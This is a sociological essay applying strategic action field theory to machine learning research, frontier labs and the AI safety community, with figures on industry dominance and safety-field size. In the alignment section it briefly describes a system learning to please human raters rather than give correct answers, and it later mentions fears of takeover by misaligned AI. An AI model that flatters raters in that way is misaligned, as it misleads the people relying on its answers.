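# Strategic action fields, incumbents and challengers in machine learning research

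## What is a strategic action field?

In sociology, a strategic action field is an arena in which people or organisations that take account of one another compete and cooperate over something they all think worth having. An industry, an academic discipline, a protest movement or a single office can be such an arena. Some members, the incumbents, have most of the influence and resources, while others, the challengers, have little of either and would often arrange things differently if they could. Machine learning research, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, fits the description fairly well. AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, began there as a marginal concern, and many of the people who work on it are now employed by the companies that build the most capable systems. Sociologists can use the vocabulary of fields to ask, with some precision, whether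 those companies have absorbed AI safety or AI safety has changed the rules under which they work.

### Members, boundaries and shared meanings

In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), the sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam define a field as a "meso-level social order", one larger than a single encounter and smaller than a whole society. Its members, who can be individuals or groups, know of one another and interact under common understandings of the field's purposes, its rules and the relationships in it, including who has power and why. In *The Gist of It*, the opening chapter of their book *A Theory of Fields* (2012), they add that these understandings are shared, "which is not to say consensual", so everyone in a field may know the rules while many detest them.

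Membership in a field depends more on whom the members themselves regard as peers and rivals than on any objective criterion. The United States has about 2,500 four-year colleges and universities, which ordinarily do not form one field. They compete within smaller groups whose members have come to see one another as comparable. Fligstein and McAdam imagine Congress taking up a bill that threatens the tax status of every institution of higher education. During the fight, the smaller groups would hardly matter, and all 2,500 institutions would form a single field, probably united against the bill. So a field's boundary moves with the issue. This is useful, but it also creates a difficulty, because an analyst who draws the boundary in the wrong place will also misjudge who is strong and who is weak.

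Members of a field share an understanding of what is at stake. They know roughly who holds which position, and so can tell friends from enemies and competitors. They also know the rules, meaning which tactics are possible, legitimate and intelligible for someone in each position. Each member has a frame for interpreting what the others do, but these frames usually differ by position. Incumbents tend to have frames that favor the existing order, while challengers tend to have oppositional ones.

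Suppose a group of selective colleges competes for strong applicants and the prestige they bring. Everybody can name the colleges at the top. It is legitimate to offer scholarships but not to spread false rumours about a rival. If the richest college abolishes its fees, its own administrators see generosity, while administrators at poorer colleges see an attempt to take their best students. Many institutional theorists would describe all of this as a single "institutional logic" of the field. Fligstein and McAdam object that such a term implies too much agreement and hides the way rules favour the powerful.

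A field reaches a settlement when conflict has died down and members again feel a general sense of order about rules and positions. In *The Gist of It*, Fligstein and McAdam place settled fields on a range from near-total consensus, which they think is exceedingly rare, to widespread dissent within a stable structure. Some fields go without a settlement for decades. Fligstein and McAdam's example is the conflict over the state of Israel, which had lasted more than 60 years when they wrote their 2011 article. All sides agree that the territory is at stake but disagree about the terms for dividing it.

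### Incumbents, challengers and governance units

Incumbents have disproportionate influence in a field, and its organisation tends to reflect their interests and views. They get the largest share of money and status, the rules benefit them, and the field's shared meanings make their privileges seem natural. Challengers occupy less favoured niches and ordinarily have little influence. They understand the prevailing order and can usually describe an alternative in which they would have a better position.

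Fligstein and McAdam expect challengers to conform most of the time, often grudgingly, while they wait for an opening. They compare the challengers' predicament to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's individually sensible choice leaves all the players worse off. Challengers would gain from a successful revolt, but a failed one could provoke incumbents to retaliate, and challengers depend for their survival on the order they want to change. Outward conformity is therefore weak evidence of what a challenger wants. A critic who adopts the field's approved methods and takes an incumbent's money may have given up on a different vision or may be waiting for a chance to pursue it, and for a while the two look the same from outside.

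"Incumbent" and "challenger" describe a member's position in a field without judging who deserves to win, and an organisation can dominate one field while it struggles in another. Some fields have no single dominant member. Where several members have roughly equal resources, they may form a coalition, and Fligstein and McAdam suggest that such a field is best thought of as a dominant coalition facing a less organised opposition.

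Many fields also contain governance units, which oversee compliance with the rules and keep the field running smoothly. Trade associations are the most common kind. Other examples are police internal affairs divisions, bond rating agencies and the agencies that accredit American universities. A governance unit belongs to the field it oversees, unlike a state regulator, which has jurisdiction over the field from outside.

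Fligstein and McAdam argue that a governance unit generally exists to protect incumbents, whatever its founders say, and seldom acts as a neutral referee. *The Gist of It* lists several ways it benefits them. It relieves incumbents of managing the whole field, makes the rules look natural, partly by collecting and standardising the information everyone relies on, and cultivates allies in government it can call on in a crisis. Their claim is a sweeping generalisation, and their examples illustrate the pattern without measuring how often it holds. Judging a particular body requires looking at who founded it, who funds it and whether it has ever ruled against a powerful member.

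### Social skill

What happens in a field depends on positions and rules, but also on people who can persuade others to act together. Fligstein's *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields* (2001) defines social skill as the ability to induce cooperation in others. He takes the idea from symbolic interactionism, the school of George Herbert Mead and Erving Goffman, which studies how people come to understand themselves and their situation by interacting with one another. Skilled actors work out how others see their own interests and identities, then describe a course of action in terms that appeal to both.

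The definition risks being circular, since one could call any winner skilled after the fact. Fligstein reduces this risk by listing tactics that an observer can identify without knowing the result. A skilled actor sets the agenda before a meeting, acts as a broker between groups that distrust each other, asks for more than she expects to get, and lets others believe that the plan was theirs. She may also persuade people that what they can get is what they wanted all along. Such actors can still fail. Skill matters little where rules and resources strongly favor the most powerful groups, and it matters most when a field is new or in turmoil.

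In this theory, strategic action is the attempt to create and maintain a stable social world by winning the cooperation of others. In *The Gist of It*, Fligstein and McAdam argue that people join groups for meaning and membership as well as material reward, and that their preferences usually grow out of what gives their lives meaning. This applies to any movement whose members believe they are averting a disaster.

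### Fields within fields

Fields contain other fields. An office in a firm can be a field with its own stakes and ranking of members. It belongs to a division, the division competes with other divisions for the firm's resources, and the firm competes in an industry. Fligstein and McAdam compare this to Russian dolls. Their later chapter limits the comparison to such formal hierarchies, which is sensible because most links between fields are looser.

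A field's proximate fields are those that have recurring ties to it and whose actions routinely affect it. For a product division in a large firm, the proximate fields outside the firm include its financiers, suppliers, customers, competitors and regulators. Distant fields have no such ties and almost no influence. Influence between proximate fields may run mainly one way, as when one depends on another for money, or about equally in both directions. Government is a special case because only state actors have formal authority to make rules for most other fields. It also consists of many fields, which may be at odds with one another. These ties matter because, in Fligstein and McAdam's view, a field's crises usually start with a disturbance in a proximate field.

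### Where the ideas come from

Sociologists borrowed the concept of a field from theoretical physics, according to an overview of field theory on the website Politika. Its best-known proponent was the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who also applied it to science. His *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975) treats science as a system of social positions and a competition for a monopoly of scientific authority. By authority he means technical ability and social power together, so the causes of what scientists do cannot be divided into purely scientific and purely social ones. He still held this view in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991), which opens by calling science a social field of forces and struggles. Fligstein and McAdam differ from him mainly in their attention to groups. Bourdieu writes mostly about individuals seeking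 advantage, whereas Fligstein and McAdam ask how organisations and movements hold together while they compete. They acknowledge exceptions in his work, including his study of the French literary field.

The terms for dominant and outsider groups go back to the sociologist William Gamson, who used "members" and "challengers" in his 1975 work on social protest. Later scholars came to prefer "incumbents" to "members". Fligstein and McAdam apply the distinction to firms, universities and government departments, and they ask how incumbents keep order as well as how challengers upset it.

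The idea of a strategic action field takes its intermediate scale and its stress on shared meanings from institutional theory, a school in the study of organisations. In the 1980s Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used the term "organisational field" and explained that organisations in the same field grow alike because they copy those that seem successful, follow the advice of professionals, or yield to pressure from governments and other organisations. Fligstein and McAdam think this account gives too little weight to power and treats actors as following scripts. In their theory, actors constantly compete for a better position, even in quiet times.

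*Strategic action fields*, a commentary on the 2011 article at the blog *Understanding Society*, welcomes the flexibility of the approach but finds its emphasis on jockeying uncomfortably close to rational choice theory, which explains social outcomes by individuals prudently pursuing their interests. The concern is that norms, identities and diffuse forms of power could then be overlooked. This is a fair warning about careless use of the theory but a less convincing criticism of the theory itself, since Fligstein describes social skill as working on people's identities and says that skilled actors do not have fixed interests of their own.

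### Machine learning research, AI safety and the frontier labs

Fligstein and McAdam take their main examples from universities, civil rights campaigns and mortgage lending. Applying their terms to computer science is an interpretation, but a reasonable one.

Machine learning researchers build programs that acquire their abilities by training on data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They work in universities and companies, and publish largely through peer-reviewed conferences. They compare methods on benchmarks, each of which combines a task, a dataset and a metric for scoring and ranking the methods. The stakes in this field include recognition for methods that work, along with the staff, money and computing power that recognition helps to attract. Beating an established benchmark is a move that everyone in the field understands. Members can still interpret the same move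 differently. When a company withholds the details of a new model, for example, its staff may see prudence where outside researchers see commercial secrecy. Chip makers, investors and the government agencies that fund or regulate the work belong to proximate fields.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or studying a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. Some of it concerns laws, standards and company conduct. The people who do it work in companies, universities, charities and government institutes, so AI safety only partly overlaps with machine learning research.

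Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. This is difficult because developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. If they reward answers that human raters approve of, for instance, the system may learn to please the raters rather than give correct answers. Alignment does not cover all of AI safety, because a system that does what its user intends can still cause harm when it helps a criminal.

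A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each lab belongs to several fields at once. It publishes research, sells products against rivals and deals with governments, and inside the company a safety team may compete with a product team for staff and computing power. A lab could therefore be an incumbent in the market while its safety team is a challenger within the company. As with the colleges, the boundaries of a field can shift. If a legislature proposed to license the training of large models, the labs, university researchers and safety advocates would all be in one field, though not necessarily on the same side.

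## What does the theory predict about change, and can it be tested?

Fligstein and McAdam expect most change in a field to be small. Incumbents and challengers constantly adjust to one another, usually without changing their ranking. Larger changes tend to begin with an exogenous shock, an event outside the field that threatens the incumbents' resources, legitimacy or allies. Open conflict follows, and then a new settlement. Their 2011 article contains 16 numbered propositions, many of them about this process, and ends with a call for researchers to test the theory empirically.

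### Where shocks come from

Sometimes outsiders enter a field and try to change its order. They can be more dangerous to incumbents than the challengers already there, because they feel no obligation to follow the field's conventions. When the Teamsters, a large American trade union, tried to organise farm workers in California in the 1970s, they upset the relative stability that Cesar Chavez had achieved among them. Outsiders are more likely to succeed if the incumbents are weak, challengers inside the field join them, and the government declines to protect the existing order.

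More often the trouble starts in a proximate field. *A Theory of Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2012) gives the example of American defence contractors at the end of the Cold War. The Pentagon had less money to spend and pushed the largest contractors to merge. They could hardly refuse their biggest customer, and the industry shrank to three large aerospace firms. A field that draws on several others for its resources should cope better with the loss of one. The book generalises this in two propositions, that fields with many connections tend to be stable and that fields that depend heavily on others tend not to be.

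Wars, depressions and the collapse of governments are much rarer and unsettle many fields at once. During China's Cultural Revolution, Mao's support for struggle against supposed counter-revolutionaries threatened people in authority in workplaces, villages and universities, and gave discontented groups a chance to attack them. Members of a single field can do little to restore order until the wider crisis ends.

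A few crises develop without any outside shock. Fligstein and McAdam suggest that small adjustments can accumulate until they undermine the relationships on which a field rests. Their example is early American baseball. After the Civil War almost 400 amateur teams competed with one another, and towns looked for better players. In 1869 Cincinnati fielded a fully professional team, which won 65 games and lost none, and amateur teams could not keep up. The first professional league formed in 1871, and its players owned the teams, but gambling scandals drove customers away and businessmen ran the league that replaced it after the 1875 season. Fligstein and McAdam think such crises are much less common than those caused by outside shocks, though they offer no count to support this. They admit that their account of how small changes build up to a tipping point is a provisional hunch.

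### How conflict starts

A shock alone does not produce a conflict. Incumbents usually have money, allies in government and a reputation for being secure, which discourages challengers from acting. Fligstein and McAdam identify three steps between a shock and an episode of contention, a period of sustained conflict in which members are unsure of the rules. First, someone must describe the shock as a threat to a group or an opportunity for it. Second, people who accept this description must gain the use of an organisation that can mobilise members and keep them going. Third, someone must break the field's rules about acceptable conduct, after which others are likely to respond in kind.

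In the earlier example of selective colleges competing for strong applicants, suppose a recession sharply reduces the number of families who can pay. Administrators at the poorer colleges start to argue that the published rankings, which reward wealth, are no longer justified. They persuade their regional association to take up the cause, and its members stop supplying data to the rankings' publisher. If the richer colleges retaliate, for example by refusing transfer students from colleges that withheld data, the conflict has begun. If the administrators had only complained to one another, the recession would have caused hardship but no conflict.

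Uncertainty can prolong a conflict once it has begun. Fligstein and McAdam cite the sociologist Andrew Walder's work on the Red Guards, the student militants of China's Cultural Revolution. He argued that their factions fought more because the general chaos forced each to react to the others than because their interests differed. In an episode of contention, incumbents usually begin by defending the old order and asking allies in government for help. Challengers are more likely to experiment, and new groups may join in.

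Many opportunities pass without conflict. In the book, Fligstein and McAdam say that this may even be the usual outcome, because organising people is hard. They are probably right, but this makes the theory harder to refute. If a large shock hits a field and nothing follows, an analyst can always say that nobody described it as an opportunity.

### What incumbents do about challengers

Incumbents deal with challengers even when there is no crisis. In Proposition 10, Fligstein and McAdam say that incumbents copy challengers' methods, co-opt challengers into arrangements the incumbents control, or merge with them. Challengers look for niches and take advantage of one another's misfortunes.

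In baseball, a second league run by businessmen emerged in 1882 as a rival to the existing one. Within a few years the two leagues agreed to cooperate and honour each other's contracts with players. The players fought the owners over this and formed their own league, which failed. Small American breweries had an easier time in the 1990s because the large brewers did not think their tiny sales were worth fighting over. A challenger can therefore survive for years in a niche without affecting how the field works.

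Successful co-optation leads to absorption, in which the challenger's people, methods and vocabulary become part of the incumbents' organisations while the ranking and rules stay the same. Co-optation is an ordinary tactic in quiet times, so absorption can happen without a shock or an open fight.

### How crises end

Fligstein and McAdam give two lists of the ways in which crises end, and the lists do not quite match. In the first they say that most crises have one of three resolutions:

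- Incumbents restore order themselves. They combine against the challengers and use the field's governance units, or they make concessions, which can include a place in the ruling coalition.
- A powerful outsider, usually the state, restores order. It may impose conditions, such as the removal of discredited incumbents or the promotion of a particular challenger.
- The field undergoes a transformation, in which its power relationships change fundamentally and an oppositional logic becomes dominant. They think this is probably the least common result.

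Proposition 16 lists four possible outcomes. The old order may return with some adjustments, most often because the state enforces the new terms, and most often at the challengers' expense. The field may break down because nobody can agree on an order or impose one. It may split into several fields, so that groups stop competing for the same ground. Or challengers may form a coalition and create a new field.

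Fligstein and McAdam do not explain why the lists differ, but one can reconcile them by asking whether the field survives in one piece. The return of the old order in Proposition 16 covers restoration by either incumbents or the state. A successful coalition of challengers amounts to transformation if its order replaces the old one, though the proposition also allows for groups that leave and settle elsewhere. Breakdown and partition are missing from the shorter list because they end the field as its members knew it. Together the lists yield five outcomes, and absorption belongs with restoration by incumbents, since a concession can consist of jobs, money and a say in decisions. In the book, Fligstein and McAdam add that the return of the old order is very common and may be the most common outcome.

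According to the theory, three conditions make transformation more likely: the shock is unusually intense, some incumbents or some of their outside allies defect, and virtually all the challengers unite in opposition. Some combination of these is supposed to raise the odds, so none is strictly necessary and even all three would not guarantee success.

Challengers struggle to unite because they have usually justified their position by how they differ from everyone else. To lead a coalition, a challenger needs an identity broad enough to include others and a plan that builds on what already exists and gives its partners something they value. Fligstein and McAdam think coalitions have the best chance when there are few challengers, their resources complement one another, and one of them is much larger than the rest. Challengers who prefer to keep their identity intact can avoid the compromises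 of a coalition by leaving the field or trying to split it, but they may fail on their own. Even a winning coalition will normally need the state to ratify the new order.

### Goldstone and Useem's objections

The most direct criticism came a year after the article, in Goldstone and Useem's *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2012). They praise the attempt to bring movements and organisations into one theory but doubt that anyone could test its propositions as they stand, because phrases such as "actions of the state" and "more connected" leave unclear what to measure. They single out Proposition 13, which states that a field is less stable the more it depends on others for resources, or the lower it is in the hierarchy of fields. The United States federal government is at the top of the hierarchy but depends almost entirely on taxes. Families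 are near the bottom, yet they usually stay together while neighbourhoods change around them.

Goldstone and Useem also argue that the theory lacks institutions and values. A prison, a company and a stamp-collecting club may all have incumbents and challengers, but they work on different principles. Employees who dislike the head of a company can leave but cannot vote him out, while citizens of a democracy can remove their leaders. Their example for values is the political scientist Edward Banfield's account of southern Italy, where loyalty to the family was so strong that people would not contribute to public goods outside it. Fligstein and McAdam do say little in the 2011 article about values that run through a whole society and limit what even a skilled actor can achieve. But Goldstone and Useem go too far when they claim that the two ignore the subjective side of social life entirely,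 since much of the theory concerns frames and identities. Goldstone and Useem also object that incumbents often start change themselves, that governance units can protect the weak, and that bystanders and counter-movements fit poorly into a contest between two sides.

Their sharpest point concerns an example that Fligstein and McAdam invented to illustrate a shock from a proximate field. The dean of an undistinguished medical school, on one campus of a large state university, wants a high-tech cancer centre. After a bitter fight, the state legislature agrees to provide most of the money but bans duplicate programmes as part of the deal, which forces another campus to close a small cancer laboratory. The legislature had also counted on extra tax revenue that never arrives, so it cuts the other campuses' budgets by an average of 3 percent. One campus president loses his job over the cuts. Elsewhere,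 several deans and department heads who have wanted the College of Education's resources for years join forces and cite the crisis as their reason for closing it.

Goldstone and Useem reply that most people would call this the routine reallocation that goes on every day in almost every organisation. They argue that if it counts as a field crisis, the theory cannot distinguish change within a social order from a challenge to that order. They mention only the 3 percent cut, which makes the example sound milder than it is, but their reply is still persuasive because nobody in the example clearly breaks the rules, which is the last of the three steps by which contention is supposed to start.

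The critics' argument is weaker when they turn to real upheavals. They point out that the governments of Tunisia and Egypt fell in 2011 without any of the listed shocks, after years of corruption by small circles of political and business leaders. Popular protests spread, and military elites turned against the rulers. This is a good reason to doubt that serious crises generally come from outside. But Fligstein and McAdam include defection by incumbents or their allies among the conditions that favour transformation, so on that point the two cases support their theory.

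### Replies and later tests

*A Theory of Fields* came out in the same year as the criticism, and parts of it address these objections, intentionally or not. On values, Fligstein and McAdam describe a department where both had worked, whose members revered their departmental constitution and appointed a "parliamentarian" to interpret it during contentious meetings. Newcomers found this odd, but years later they were irritated by new colleagues who did not show the document enough respect. Fligstein and McAdam conclude that such shared meaning is central to virtually every settlement. This is a reasonable answer about values within a field, but it does not address Banfield's southern Italians, whose values came from the family.

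Fligstein and McAdam offer a criterion for crises that the article lacked. A real crisis exists when the major groups have difficulty reproducing their privileges because the rules that governed interaction no longer work. By this standard, the cancer centre causes no crisis on most of the campuses. The legislature still controls the budget, and the deans who close the College of Education are using power they already had. Goldstone and Useem are therefore right about the example, but the distinction they ask for can be drawn. This is easier in retrospect, since Fligstein and McAdam admit that a crisis can be hard to tell from ordinary contention at the outset.

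The book does less to answer the demand for tests. It contains two long histories, of racial politics in the United States and of the market in mortgage-backed securities, but it presents them as illustrations and says that the comparison is "not a theory testing exercise". It also advises analysts to establish who the players are, what resources they have and which competing visions of the field are realistic (usually two or three), so that the eventual winners do not seem inevitable. This is sensible, but a few paragraphs later the book says that when poorly resourced challengers win, they may have had resources that observers had underrated. That weakens the advice, because an analyst who identifies the decisive resource only after seeing the result can explain any result.

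Goldstone and Useem propose a stricter procedure. Researchers should specify in advance which events and relationships go with stability or instability, then check whether these appear in the records of stable and unstable cases. They had done this for prisons and found that riots occurred where wardens would not cooperate with the state or staff would not cooperate with wardens. The prisoners' own organisation was not enough to explain the riots.

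Later researchers have mostly applied the theory without testing it. Li, Feng and Wan (2024) reviewed this research in Chinese in *战略行动场域理论研究新进展* ("New advances in research on strategic action field theory"). They searched two databases for work published between 2011 and 2022 and kept 107 of the 311 records they found. They conclude that quantitative studies are few and measures remain immature. Of the 13 studies from leading journals that they summarise in detail, they classify seven as qualitative, four as quantitative, one as mixed and one as theoretical.

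Three of the four quantitative studies examine how a member's position or skill affects outcomes. McDonnell and King (2013) found that companies with a strong reputation were more likely than peripheral ones to increase their public claims of good works after a boycott. McDonnell and Werner (2016) found that boycotts did more damage to companies of lower standing, which had more of their political donations returned and won fewer government contracts. Klyver and Arenius (2022) followed aspiring Danish entrepreneurs for three years and found that networking with close contacts raised the chances of starting a business for those with high social skill but lowered them for those with little. The fourth study, by Marano and Kostova (2016), traced the social responsibility practices of multinational companies to pressures in their home and host countries. These results fit the theory, but none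 of the studies measured how a crisis ended, so they do not test the theory's predictions about restoration and transformation.

The qualitative studies come closer to those predictions, and some complicate them. According to Li and colleagues, Barinaga (2020) studied a social venture that relied on more powerful partners for resources and argued that such reliance can lead to co-optation and a drift from the original mission. Kim and Schifeling (2022) studied B Corps, companies certified for their social and environmental conduct, and found that the incumbents' countermeasures reduced the threat in the short term but also spurred the challengers to develop. In a history of agency work in Germany from 1949 to 2004, Helfen (2015) concluded that challengers could reverse the balance of power by redrawing and crossing the field's boundaries. Pedeliento and colleagues (2020) found that established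 gin producers sometimes let challengers in and cooperated with them, which is unexpected given Fligstein and McAdam's picture of incumbents as defenders of the status quo.

These are single cases, and researchers do not always label positions consistently. Fuchs and Hinderer (2016), also in the Chinese review, noticed that observers of energy projects often called state actors incumbents because of their political power, although most of those actors were not competing in the field. Analysts who disagree about who the incumbents are will also disagree about whether the incumbents won.

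Ties between fields raise a similar problem. In *The Path of the Law Review*, Kluttz tries to explain why student-edited American law journals have persisted despite long criticism. Reformers have wanted professors to take them over and introduce peer review, for example, but such changes have come only piecemeal, according to *Bringing Change to the Law* (2019), a blog post about his article. Kluttz argues that field theorists have paid too little attention to how connections with other fields can reinforce an institution, and he borrows from research on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. Fligstein and McAdam had already noted that connections are a source of both strength and weakness, but a prediction requires knowing beforehand which effect a particular connection will have.

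### Telling the outcomes apart

Breakdown is fairly easy to recognise, because organisations come and go and nobody agrees on ends or means. The other outcomes can resemble one another for years. Fligstein and McAdam give no checklist, so the signs below are an interpretation of their definitions.

| Outcome | Ranking | Rules | Challengers' people and ideas | Evidence against this reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
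| Absorption | The same organisations stay on top | Members judge success as before, though the vocabulary may change | People take jobs with incumbents and depend on them for resources | The challengers' standard repeatedly stops incumbents from doing something they want to do |
| Partition into separate fields | Each field has its own leaders | Each field has its own standards, meeting places and credentials | People work mainly with one another and judge one another's work | The groups still compete for the same posts, money and recognition |
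| Restoration by the state | Most leaders stay, though the state may remove or promote some | A law, court ruling or agency decision ends the dispute, and officials enforce it | Challengers get what the state's terms allow, often very little | Members had already agreed on the same terms and would keep them without enforcement |
| Transformation | Former challengers, or incumbents who joined them, hold the leading positions | The challengers' aims become the test that members apply to everyone, incumbents included | Ideas prevail even if the organisations that first held them disappear | Leaders return to the old standards as soon as the new ones become expensive |

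Absorption and early transformation are the hardest outcomes to tell apart, because in both, former challengers work for incumbents and everyone uses the challengers' language. The best evidence comes from cases where the challengers' standard conflicts with something the incumbents badly want. An analyst also needs to decide in advance where the field's boundary lies, who the incumbents were at the start, and how long an arrangement must last to count as a settlement. Otherwise the analyst could easily choose the boundary or date that gives the preferred answer.

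The partition row fits the case of Italian corporate lawyers. *Field Partitioning* (Faulconbridge and Muzio, 2021) follows the development of corporate law into a distinct space within the Italian legal field. According to Li and colleagues' summary, this subfield emerged as its members turned to new opportunities, grew through networks inside and outside the legal field, and consolidated by distinguishing itself from its parent. Both the networks and the separate identity match the row. The case would be better described as absorption if established law firms had hired a few corporate specialists and carried on as before, and as transformation if the corporate lawyers' way of working had become the standard for every Italian lawyer. The separation is a matter of degree, however, because the subfield remains inside the larger legal field. The study also suggests that a field can divide because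 some of its members find something new to do, even if none of them has first lost a fight over the old order.

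## Who holds power in machine learning research, and where does AI safety stand?

The boundary of a field is hard to draw in AI because the same organisations interact in at least three fields, each with its own ranking.

### Three overlapping fields

In academic machine learning, researchers compete for one another's recognition through conference papers, citations and benchmark results. The largest conference, NeurIPS, had about 26,400 attendees in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Frontier labs compete in a market for customers, investors, staff and computing power, where a good product counts for more than a well-cited paper. In AI policy, officials, companies, academics and campaigners argue over which harms the law should address and who should bear the cost.

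Other boundaries are defensible. *Problematising speed in and around organisations* (Baird, 2021), a doctoral thesis that applies Bourdieu's sociology to AI in Britain, puts technology companies, government and pressure groups in a single field. Baird interviewed 33 people and observed 20 events, and found that military, economic and political actors mostly saw speed as an advantage, while civil society groups, and to a lesser extent universities and professional bodies, warned that haste could cut short safety precautions. A single field suits Baird's question of who sets the pace of AI, but it would be less useful here because it hides that strength in one arena does not automatically carry over to another.

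Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, is an incumbent in the market but, by one measure, has little standing in academic machine learning. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic had the top American model, 2.7 percent ahead of its best Chinese rival. The same institute's chart of the organisations with the most papers among the 100 most cited each year from 2021 to 2024 includes Google, Microsoft and several universities, but not Anthropic. This measure is narrow, since it covers only 100 papers a year and safety researchers often publish their work as preprints and blog posts, but academics recognise it.

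Policy is different again, because only officials can make binding rules. A lab that asks for stricter rules than a government wants is a challenger there, however good its models are. People with no product to sell can also be influential. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, became a prominent voice on the risk of human extinction from AI. In October 2024 he was appointed chair of a European Commission working group on its code of practice for AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

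Policymakers also disagree about what safety means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights includes discrimination and bias among the harms that a safe system should avoid in ordinary use. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate around it without sharing a definition. Officials' frequent use of the word is therefore poor evidence that the people who first campaigned for AI safety are getting what they want.

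### Industry's lead in figures

Stanford HAI's figures show companies far ahead in building models and far behind in publishing papers.

| Measure | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 87 of 95 | 1 of 95 |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs, United States and Canada, 2024 | 62.75% | 31.59% |
| AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 6 | The largest group |

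The data on models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that hand-picks models that advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. These criteria probably favour organisations that can afford large training runs, but selection can't explain a gap as wide as 87 to 1. Five of the other seven models were collaborations between companies and universities. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Since 2014 Google has produced 191, compared with 26 each for Stanford and Tsinghua, the leading universities, and 13 for Anthropic.

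The main reason is the cost of computing. Less than a decade ago a university lab could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of this capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. So the incumbents themselves depend heavily on a proximate field, chipmaking, and Fligstein and McAdam would count this dependence as a source of instability.

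Industry's share of the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024, which may partly reflect how Stanford HAI classified papers rather than a loss of influence. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so Stanford HAI must have counted at least one joint paper in another category. Companies have also become more secretive, and they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. A lab that keeps its methods secret gets fewer citations but may keep its lead in the market.

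The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, while industry's share "stayed flat", according to Stanford HAI. Yet *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post about the same report, gives that share as 77 percent in 2022, and it was 62.75 percent in 2024. The figures are consistent if the number of graduates entering industry, rather than their share, stayed flat, because 77 percent of the 2022 total is about 63 percent of a total that is 22 percent larger. In that case, companies hired as many new PhDs as before and universities took most of the additional ones.

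Universities are still incumbents in publishing, and they train the people everyone else wants to hire, but they have become challengers in building models. This gives companies some control over academic research, because academics who want to study the most advanced systems can examine only what the companies choose to release.

### How large is AI safety?

No official body counts the people who work on AI safety. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page on efforts to expand AI safety work, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. It puts annual growth since 2020 at 21 percent for the technical group and 30 percent for the rest. The technical group is equal to little more than 2 percent of NeurIPS attendance.

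The total comes from a list of 70 technical organisations and 45 others, with the staff at each estimated mostly from their websites. The list leaves out people who do safety research outside recognised safety organisations, including many academics, and appears to miss several Chinese groups. It also overcounts, because some of the listed institutes study ethics or the humanities as well as catastrophic risk.

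By this count, frontier labs employ only about 90 technical safety researchers, or one in seven of the total: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These figures are probably too low, since outsiders cannot easily tell who inside a company does safety work. If the count is right, the labs have not absorbed the field by hiring it, but if their true total is several times higher, they may already employ the largest single group.

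AI safety papers are also hard to count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 1,780 of them by combining an existing collection of peer-reviewed work with papers from 35 labs and individual researchers. Their sample runs to July 2025 and misses work from outside those sources. Even so, the total is far smaller than the roughly 258,000 AI papers that researchers published in 2024 alone.

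The best available funding figure is a second-hand estimate, cited in *Field Building Analysis*, that philanthropists gave $110 million to $130 million to AI safety in 2024. That excludes government institutes and whatever the labs spend on their own safety teams, which could easily be more. We therefore can't tell from this figure who pays for most AI safety research, though knowing would help a good deal in judging how independent the research is.

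### The community behind the numbers

The AI safety community has become very visible for its small size. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how its members recruit one another and produce knowledge, looking at four "sites": web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the study of risks to human survival.

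The four activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows debates on the forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a technology company building large language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers that other members of the community post online. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped up this process by financing many such projects through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community survived. According to Ahmed and colleagues, its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees them a continuing say in debates about AI.

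In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, the community had acquired an organisation that could mobilise people. The study is convincing on this point but offers less evidence of influence. Having members inside a company shows access to decisions, but not whether they change any. The choice of sites may also exaggerate the community's unity, since forums and prize competitions attract its most committed members. The study could easily miss an engineer who tests models for security flaws and never reads the forums. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than expected to the standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common such dissent is, but they show that experts in the field disagree about its basic assumptions.

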